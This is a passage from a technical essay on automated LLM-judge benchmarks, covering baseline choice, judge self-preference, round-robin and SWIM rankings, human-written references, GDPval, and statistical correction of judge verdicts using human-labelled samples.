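| Challengers' win rate with a neutral judge | Informative prompts | Win rate with the offset | Informative prompts with the offset |
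|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| 30% | 42.0% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 40.1% | 48.1% |
| 70% | 42.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 85.8% | 24.4% |

With a strong baseline, the offset makes each prompt less informative. At a neutral win rate of 30%, the benchmark would need about a fifth more prompts to compensate. With a weak baseline, the offset makes each prompt more informative because it brings the contests closer to even. Overlap therefore reduces the benchmark's informativeness most when the judge is also one of the best models in the comparison, as it often is.

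Informative prompts are not always reliable, because a judge that picked winners at random would make half of all prompts informative. In the DeepSeek-V3 results, differences in informativeness account for 59% of the variation in how well baselines reproduced the full ranking.

The researchers also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. If one challenger does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 617 informative prompts. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. Using the size of each win as well as its direction reduces the total to about 930 for an average baseline, which is still more than the benchmark has.

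Benchmark designers can find a suitable baseline with a small trial. With eight or more models and only ten prompts, estimates of informativeness had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the full results. Zhao and colleagues also used a small trial to choose the baseline for their 20-judge panel. They first tried GPT-4-0613 on 5% of their data, but it lost so often that the leading models were hard to separate. They replaced it with Qwen1.5-32B, which had finished in the middle of the trial ranking, and the separation improved substantially. A baseline of the right strength can still be a bad choice if it is related to a challenger, as Qwen1.5-32B was to the surprise winner, Qwen1.5-110B.

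### A baseline judged by its own model

One pairing in the 22-baseline experiment comes close to an exact overlap. Qwen3 235B was one of the baselines, and an Instruct version of Qwen3 235B, possibly a later release, was one of the judges. If the overlap made this baseline less useful, its ranking should be worst under its own judge:

| Judge | Correlation with the judge's full ranking | Average for all 22 baselines | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Average for all 22 baselines |
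|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.827 | 0.902 | 0.476 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.419 | 0.343 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.844 | 0.901 | 0.571 | 0.480 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.524 | 0.510 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.476 | 0.413 |

The two Qwen judges have the lowest correlations with their full rankings, but DeepSeek-V3 is only slightly higher. The gap between 0.827 and 0.844 amounts to two pairs of models out of 231. When rankings were compared with human votes, Qwen3 235B was a better than average baseline under every judge, including itself, so an overlap between judge and baseline evidently does not have to ruin a ranking.

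The results look worse when the baseline is one of OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, two open models from OpenAI, gave unusually poor rankings when the baseline was o3, o4-mini or o3-mini-high (o3-mini with more reasoning). Across these three baselines, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.74 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.80 for GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the other three judges. Family preference would produce this pattern by making strong baselines behave like even stronger ones. But GPT-OSS may instead be better at noticing when a reasoning model has solved a hard problem correctly. I also picked these three baselines after seeing the results, and both judges did well with other OpenAI baselines, such as o1 and GPT-4.5.

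Rank correlations cannot show which explanation is right. However, the researchers released all their judgments, which include enough comparisons of the same answers by several judges to calculate the theory section's double difference for Qwen3 235B.

### Circular preferences

Rankings can also depend on the baseline because a judge's preferences do not always follow a consistent order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for circular preferences on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They tested four groups of three models, and the judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order. The preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 6% of prompts in the three groups that included a large difference in strength, and on 8.5% in the group of three similar models.

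These figures overstate the problem. The researchers treated any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and counted patterns such as "A beats B, B ties with C, A ties with C" as inconsistent, but a consistent judge can produce that pattern. If it prefers A to B with probability 0.53 and B to C with probability 0.48, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will prefer A to C with probability 0.51, which counts as a tie. Without the tie range, the share of inconsistent prompts falls to between 0.25% and 2.9%.

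Most of the inconsistency also came from sensitivity to answer order. In the group of similar models, swapping the answers changed at least one of the judge's preferences on 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing made its preferences less sensitive to order but raised the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 153. Arena-Hard's judge is also asked for an explanation, so its preferences may be circular more often than those of AlpacaEval's judge.

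When the researchers averaged over all the prompts, they found no circular preferences among 20 models, but they did find smaller departures from a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, which scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have scored 68% against Claude, but it scored 72%. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but a constant self-preference cannot explain the difference, because it would raise GPT-4 Turbo's log-odds equally against GPT-4o and Claude. A constant self-preference also creates no circular preferences, so a judge can pass every test for them and still be heavily biased towards itself.

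Even mild departures from transitivity can change the order of closely ranked models. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking.

### Every model against every other

A round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, avoids relying on a single opponent. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled one:

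| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently from people, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin, raw | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

With length control, the round robin corrects a net four pairs of models. Length control itself corrects 18 in AlpacaEval, so the preference for long answers distorted this leaderboard far more than the fixed baseline did. Not all of the four corrections come from removing the overlap between judge and baseline, because the round robin also uses many more judgments and avoids a baseline that is stronger than most challengers.

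In a round robin, the judge's self-preference no longer lowers every other model's score. The Bradley-Terry fit instead adds that preference to the estimated strength of the judge's own model, which may then rank too high. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third in the length-controlled round robin, compared with fifth in the human ranking. The next table shows each model's lead over Claude 3 Opus in Elo points, which I calculated from the ratings that Xu and colleagues report, to check whether GPT-4 Turbo's result stands out.

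| Model | Lead with people | Lead with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (the judge) | −4 | +50 | +54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | +3 | +61 | +58 |
| GPT-4o | +24 | +71 | +47 |
| GPT-4-0314 | −38 | −39 | −1 |
| Yi-Large (01.AI) | −34 | +49 | +83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | +12 | −20 | −32 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, gains 54 points on Claude, or about 0.3 in log-odds. Two other recent OpenAI models gain about as much, and Yi-Large, from an unrelated company, gains more, so the results show no special favour for the judge's own answers. The judge may prefer a style that all four models share, or it may underrate Claude. The differences are approximate because the two rating scales have different spreads.

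The main drawback of a round robin is its cost. Twenty models make 190 pairings, compared with 19 when one of them is the baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper scheme, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model that is already in the ranking.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates the new model's strength from the result.
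3. The new model plays the closest model in strength that it has not yet met, and the fit is updated.
4. Step 3 repeats until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

By this rule, ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings, and adding a 21st takes five more instead of 20. Without length control, the rankings matched Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

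If the number of judgments is fixed, a benchmark may do better to use more prompts than to make more comparisons per prompt. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, held the number of judgments constant and varied the number of comparisons per prompt. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell when they made more comparisons per prompt and so used fewer prompts. They also tried 18 baselines and found that, for most strong judges, stronger baselines gave worse rankings.

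### Several baselines, or the most relevant one

Using a few baselines is a compromise between one opponent and a full tournament. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, compares each challenger with three baselines on 1,024 tasks, citing noise and bias as the reasons for not relying on one. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers using a checklist for each task. A clear win earns 1 point, a narrow win 0.5 and a tie 0, with matching penalties for losses. The final score is the average over the three baselines.

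If the judge favours only one of the three baselines, averaging the results across them shrinks the offset to about a third, just as averaging across three judges does when one is biased. Averaging doesn't reduce the judge's favour for particular challengers, because that affects their results against all three baselines. Using several baselines makes rankings less dependent on one unlucky choice. But in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, adding randomly chosen baselines improved the average ranking less than avoiding the strongest model as a baseline did.

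Papers that compare training methods often need no outside baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing a new method directly with the most similar existing one. For up to three models, they suggest comparing every pair, which takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

A direct comparison of the two Llama models trained by Qu and colleagues would be more precise than comparing their separate win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo could judge it without grading its own answers. The win rates, 19.2% and 22.7%, are 0.21 apart in log-odds, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better Llama model would score about 55% against the other. On 805 prompts with independent verdicts, that is about three standard errors above an even result. The 3.5-point difference between the separate win rates is only 1.7 standard errors, or somewhat more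 after allowing for the prompts and baseline answers they share.

### Scoring answers one at a time

A judge can also score each answer alone, for example from 0 to 9, which removes the baseline. But if the judge is biased towards one challenger over another, that bias still affects the difference between their scores.

Gao and colleagues compared this approach with pairwise judging. They ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's prompts and calculated the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena. For the comparisons with a single opponent, the baseline was GPT-4-0314, as in the original Arena-Hard:

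| Judge | Single answers, average score | Every pair of models | GPT-4-0314 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.899 |

Comparing every pair of models barely changes the correlations for the GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judges. The largest improvement is for Qwen2.5 72B, which is unrelated to the GPT-4-0314 baseline. If the shared developer were the main problem with that baseline, the OpenAI judges should have improved most. With only 18 models, though, small differences in these correlations are uncertain.

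Single-answer scoring worked well for the strongest judges but badly for Llama. Gao and colleagues found that some open judges gave nearly every answer the same score, which left little basis for ranking. All the methods they tested also became much less accurate when the models being ranked were close in strength.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested how often judges agree with people on individual pairs. One set had 319 deliberately misleading pairs, in which one answer followed the instruction and the other was polished but did not follow it. The other set contained ordinary answers from MT-Bench.

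| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |

Seeing two answers together made the judges more easily misled by polished writing but better at ordinary comparisons. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described the bad answer's flaws and then chose it anyway. They propose having the judge assess each answer separately, then compare the two using both assessments. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading pairs to 78.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs to 64.1%. The experiment did not measure self-preference, but a judge that is easily swayed by style may also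 be more easily swayed by its own style.

Pombal and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a script can check, such as avoiding commas. They divided how often a judge overrates its own worse answers by how often it overrates those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the open models they tested in every format, scoring an answer as a whole gave about the same ratio as checking it against a list of requirements, and both gave clearly lower ratios than comparing two answers.

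Self-preference persisted in the checklist format, even on programming tasks where each requirement was a test that the program either passed or failed. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio may be this high because GPT-5 rarely made errors on other models' programs, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5 may also repeat, when judging, the mistake it made when writing the program. On IFEval, most judges' ratios were indistinguishable from 1.

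For a leaderboard, the more useful result comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with human-written checklists. HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the group of judges did. Without a baseline, this kind of error changes the position of the judge's own model but does not affect the scores of unrelated models.

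## Human anchors: human votes, human-written baselines and calibration samples

A judge can still favour particular challengers after the baseline is changed or removed, and a panel of language models cannot reveal a preference that all of them share. Both problems call for a standard from outside the models, usually one that people provide. People can vote on the answers, write the baseline answers, or label a small sample used to correct the judge's other verdicts.

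### GPT-4 and people on the same answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, also called LIMA, on 1,000 examples and compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models, including GPT-4. Crowd workers picked the better answer in each pair or called a tie. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs using the same instructions. When LIMA's opponent was GPT-4, the judge was also the baseline.

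People rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, while GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own on 19%. The first figure includes ties and the second does not, so the gap is not enough to show strong self-preference. If people judged 20% of prompts to be ties and GPT-4 judged 10% to be ties, LIMA's win rate, counting each tie as half a win, would be 33% with people as judges and 24% with GPT-4, a difference of 0.44 in log-odds. If the shares of ties were 30% and 18%, both win rates would be 28%.

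A gap between comparable figures could still have causes other than self-preference. For example, GPT-4 may detect errors that crowd workers miss. The double difference from the theory section, with people as the second judge, would help check this. If GPT-4 also judged LIMA less favourably than people did when the opponent was Anthropic's Claude, self-preference would not explain that gap. Zhou and colleagues report only that GPT-4's verdicts largely followed the same trends as the human ones. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because GPT-4 was already one of the strongest opponents and favouring its own answers would hardly have changed the pattern.

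The study's agreement figures do not settle the matter either. On a shared set of 50 pairs, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, with a standard error of around five points. The researchers drew the pairs at random, so perhaps ten included an answer by GPT-4.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena can show

Benchmark designers mostly rely on a different human check, their benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena. If a judge's self-preference lowered every challenger's log-odds of beating the baseline by 0.4, a model that people prefer to the baseline on 58% of prompts would score 48%, and the correlation could still be 1. Agreement with Chatbot Arena can therefore support a benchmark's ranking, but not a claim that a model is better or worse than the baseline. Such a claim requires human votes on the same pairs of answers.

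High agreement with people on individual verdicts also doesn't guarantee accurate win rates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of prompts, its win rate can still be off by as much as 1 − r, because all the disagreements may favor the same model. They cite 85% agreement between the judge and experts on MT-Bench. In the worst case, each model's win rate would then be off by 15 points, so the judge could misorder two models almost 30 points apart. In practice, errors partly cancel, but those caused by self-preference do not.

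A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank models well. Dorner and his co-authors simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and made random mistakes on the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly. For a ranking, the number of mistakes matters less than whether they hurt some models more than others.

One of their proofs describes an extreme form of the shared-mistakes problem. In it, a model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every challenger gets right all the questions the model does, plus some more. The resulting ranking is exactly backwards, because each additional correct answer counts as an error. A pairwise judge can do better because it is given both answers and may judge the challenger's correct. But the more strongly it favours its own answer, the closer its ranking comes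 to this reversed one.

On Chatbot Arena's prompts, judges agree with individual voters much less than 85% of the time. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Seven judges using the same tuned prompt scored between 0.11 and 0.17. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means agreeing on 58.5% of pairs. The researchers did little better when they judged 200 prompts themselves, with a kappa of 0.2 against the original voters.

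Single votes are very noisy, so Chatbot Arena combines large numbers of them to get a stable ranking. This averages out individual quirks but not preferences that most voters share, such as a preference for bold text, which style control is meant to adjust for. An automated judge may match the raw votes partly because it favors the same formatting as the voters.

Human panels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that executives face, favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding a newer model may mean rerunning the whole study, because the original experts are no longer available.

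### Human answers as a reference

Human-written answers can be stored and reused without taking more of people's time. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,258 instructions with such answers. For most types of task, the judge is given the human answer as a reference while it compares the challenger's answer with the baseline, an answer by Llama 3.1 405B. The judge is Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge and the baseline still come from the same developer.

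The researchers also compared the models' answers with the human-written ones. All four judges, two versions of GPT-4 and two Llama models, strongly preferred the models' answers. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges liked the style of machine-written text and overlooked other qualities, such as correctness. They may be right, but the study's human annotators never saw the human-written answers, so it is unclear whether people would have chosen differently.

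The human answers were more useful as references. Four annotators had compared each of 1,752 pairs of model answers, and the researchers checked how often a judge matched the most common verdict among three of the four:

| Judge | Without a reference | With a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| The smaller Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

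The fourth annotator matched the other three 67.0% of the time. References by GPT-4 Turbo helped every judge less than human-written ones did. This suggests that Arena-Hard, where the judge compares both candidates with its own draft, could produce more accurate verdicts if a human-written answer replaced the draft. The change would also remove any resemblance between the draft and the baseline that arises because the same model wrote both.

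HREF's final version uses whichever method worked best for each of 11 task types, including a simple measure of text similarity for two. It agrees with the annotators 69.4% of the time. This figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the methods using the same pairs they used to measure agreement. It also doesn't mean the method judges better than people do, since a consistent judge can match a majority more often than one person with individual tastes.

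Llama 3.1 70B, the judge, was also one of the 37 challengers. It scored 49.8% and tied for first place with Mistral Large, which scored 47.6%. The scores for separate tasks suggest that self-preference does not explain Llama's lead. That lead came from tasks with short, checkable answers, such as reasoning over numerical data, where Llama scored 57.1% and Mistral 26.0%. Mistral did better at brainstorming, open-ended writing, rewriting, summarising and combining several documents, where a judge's preference for its own style should matter most.

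A preference for the Llama baseline could still have lowered the scores of all the unrelated challengers. The researchers repeated part of the study with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and found similar levels of agreement between the judges and people. This comparison tests how accurate the judges are, but not whether the Llama baseline made the win rates too low.

### Expert work as the baseline

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses human work as the baseline. It covers 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work and the finished product, often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took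 more than an hour on average, and each model had nine comparisons per task.

In the original October 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. According to Aigazine, the figure for OpenAI's models later rose from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These scores count a tie as a full success, so 50% does not mean a model is as good as the experts. Two equally good professionals who tied on 20% of tasks would each win or tie 60% of the time.

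The human graders had some of the same weaknesses as automated judges. They could sometimes have guessed the author, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Presentation also affected their choices, as a prompt that mainly told GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five points. Some of the improvement was more than superficial, because the prompt also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files.

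OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A pair of verdicts earns half credit if only one is a tie. The grader agreed with people less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers.

Self-preference is plausible here, but low agreement does not show which way the grader erred. Agreement also depends on how one-sided the results are. GPT-4o beat the professional on only 12.5% of tasks, so a grader that always chose the professional could have agreed with people up to 87.5% of the time. Comparing the average scores that the grader and the experts gave each model would be a more direct test. If GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models, its scores should exceed the experts' by more for those models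 than for the others.

A professional's work as the baseline ends the overlap, because no judge model wrote it. But if the judge prefers machine-written text, as the HREF experiment suggests, every challenger now benefits. Take models X and Y from the theory section, where X is slightly better but the judge favours Y by 0.3 in log-odds. Suppose the judge also prefers machine-written text to human work of equal quality by 0.4, and the human baseline is as good as the original one:

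| | Neutral judge | Judge's own answers as baseline | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55.0% | 45.0% | 64.6% |
| Y | 50.0% | 47.5% | 66.8% |

The scores were too low before and are now too high, while Y still ranks above X. A win rate above 50% against human work is therefore weak evidence that a model has surpassed people when the judge is automated. GDPval's main results avoid this problem because people did the grading.

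Like any fixed opponent, a human baseline becomes less useful as the tested models surpass it. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that stronger models could eventually replace the professionals as the baseline. If OpenAI chose one of its own models and kept the GPT-5 grader, the benchmark's baseline and grader would again come from the same developer.

### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

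It is cheaper to have the judge evaluate everything and have people check a random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts that error from the judge's overall result.

Suppose the judge gives a challenger a win rate of 40% on a large set of prompts. On a smaller labelled set, the judge's figure is 41% and people's is 47%. The judge is 6 points too low where both can be compared, so the corrected estimate is 40 + (47 − 41) = 46%. In general, with N prompts that only the judge evaluated and n that people also labelled:

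corrected win rate = judge's average on the N prompts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the n prompts

The method does not require knowing why the judge was wrong. The same 6 points include any effects of self-preference, a bias toward long answers and plain misjudgment. The method recovers the win rate that these particular people would have given, including the effect of any preferences of their own.

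The correction adds random error, because it comes from a small sample. The variance of the estimate is

variance(judge's verdict) / N + variance(judge's verdict − human verdict) / n

The first term is small when N is large. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree, and if they disagree often enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight for the corrected estimate is

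λ = covariance(human verdict, judge's verdict) / [(1 + n/N) × variance(judge's verdict)]

The table applies these formulas to the example, assuming 805 prompts (as in AlpacaEval), human labels for 100 of them, and no ties. The first three columns of results are standard errors in percentage points. The last is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction | 100 labels are worth |
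|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 230 |
| 20% of prompts | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 146 |
| 34% of prompts | 5.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 110 |

The disagreement in the last row is close to that between GDPval's automated grader and the experts. A judge that disagrees with experts this often adds almost nothing to 100 human labels.

Each challenger needs its own labelled sample. Applying one model's 6-point correction to the whole leaderboard would assume that the judge is equally wrong about every model, and would leave the ranking and any favouritism unchanged. With 100 labels each, 20 challengers need 2,000 human comparisons. These would cost $600 at the rate AlpacaEval's maintainers paid crowd workers, or take over 2,000 hours of expert time if each comparison took more than an hour, as in GDPval.

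Even then, a standard error of about 4 points is too large for many comparisons. The two Llama models in Qu and colleagues' work were only 3.5 points apart. Labelling the same prompts for both models helps because some of the error cancels, and evaluators can choose the weights that estimate the difference most precisely. But Dorner and his co-authors warn that choosing new weights for every pair gives each model several different scores, which may not fit into one consistent ranking.

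*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper, builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the true positive rate, here the share of people's wins for the challenger that the judge also calls wins, and the false positive rate, the share of people's losses that the judge calls wins. In its simplest form, the idea rests on this relation:

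true win rate = (judge's win rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example with 20% disagreement, the two rates are 72.3% and 13.2%, so the correction raises the judge's 40% to 45.3%. Rates measured on one pairing may give the wrong correction for another. A judge that is also the baseline should have a lower true positive rate than it has with a neutral opponent, and a higher one for challengers it favours.

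### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. However many prompts the judge evaluates, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and his co-authors prove that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box does better when people label a random sample. A correlation of 0.6, as in the row with 20% disagreement, gives a maximum of 1.56.

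Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the models they evaluate. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² cannot exceed one half. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

This condition makes most sense for tests with right answers, where agreement and score both reflect ability, whereas a win rate also depends on the opponent. A challenger that wins 47% of the time falls outside the condition with any judge that agrees with people more than half the time, and the first row of the table shows that such a judge can more than double the value of the labels. But swapping wins and losses doesn't change the correlation, so the limit also applies when the challenger loses by a wide margin. If the challenger wins only 20% of the time, for example, the limit applies to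 every judge that agrees with people between 50% and 80% of the time.

The measured savings were small even where the proof does not apply. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert verdicts as the standard, the maximum saving stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On MMLU, with yes-or-no scores, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts helped somewhat, which is a point in favour of AlpacaEval's scoring method.

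High agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge reduces the need for human labels. Suppose people prefer the challenger on 10% of prompts, and the judge picks it on a random 10%. The judge has the right win rate and agrees with people on 82% of prompts, yet its verdicts contain no information about which prompts the challenger won. Confirming that its win rate is right would require human labels, and the judge's verdicts would add nothing to an estimate made from those labels.

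### Adding a new model to existing human votes

Chatbot Arena's many human votes on older models can help rate a new one. In JudgeArena, the software package by Lushtaku and colleagues, the new model answers prompts from past battles, and a judge compares its answers with those of the models that took part. A Bradley-Terry fit then combines these verdicts with the human votes, which help determine the older models' strengths. The judge's verdicts place the new model among them.

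The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, and the software turns the difference into a probability. A score of 10 against 9 counts as a 57% chance of winning, and 10 against 1 as 94%. Using these probabilities instead of plain wins and losses made the ratings more accurate.

To test the method, the researchers replaced the human votes in 2,000 battles among 20 models with verdicts from Google's Gemma 4 and recalculated the ratings. The new ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 Elo points. An error that large would make one of two evenly matched models appear to win 57.7% of the time, a shift of 0.31 in log-odds, which is similar to the effect of a moderate self-preference. Part of the difference is probably noise, since a rating based on about 100 battles has a standard error of roughly 35 points.

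This differs somewhat from placing one new model among human votes, because the judge replaced the votes on all 20 models at once. The average error also combines models that Gemma rated too high with those it rated too low. Separate averages for each developer would show whether Google's models gained the most.

As with several baselines, using many opponents dilutes the judge's favour for any one of them but not its favour for the new model. A favour of 0.3 in log-odds would raise the new model's rating by about 52 points. In the package's case study, the two versions of Olmo-3-7B, with and without extended reasoning, were only 32 points apart, at 886 and 854. The judge, Gemma, comes from a different developer and probably treats the two versions alike, so their order may still be right. The order would be much less certain if a new Gemma model were 32 points ahead of an unrelated competitor,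 and human votes on a sample of its battles would be the way to check.
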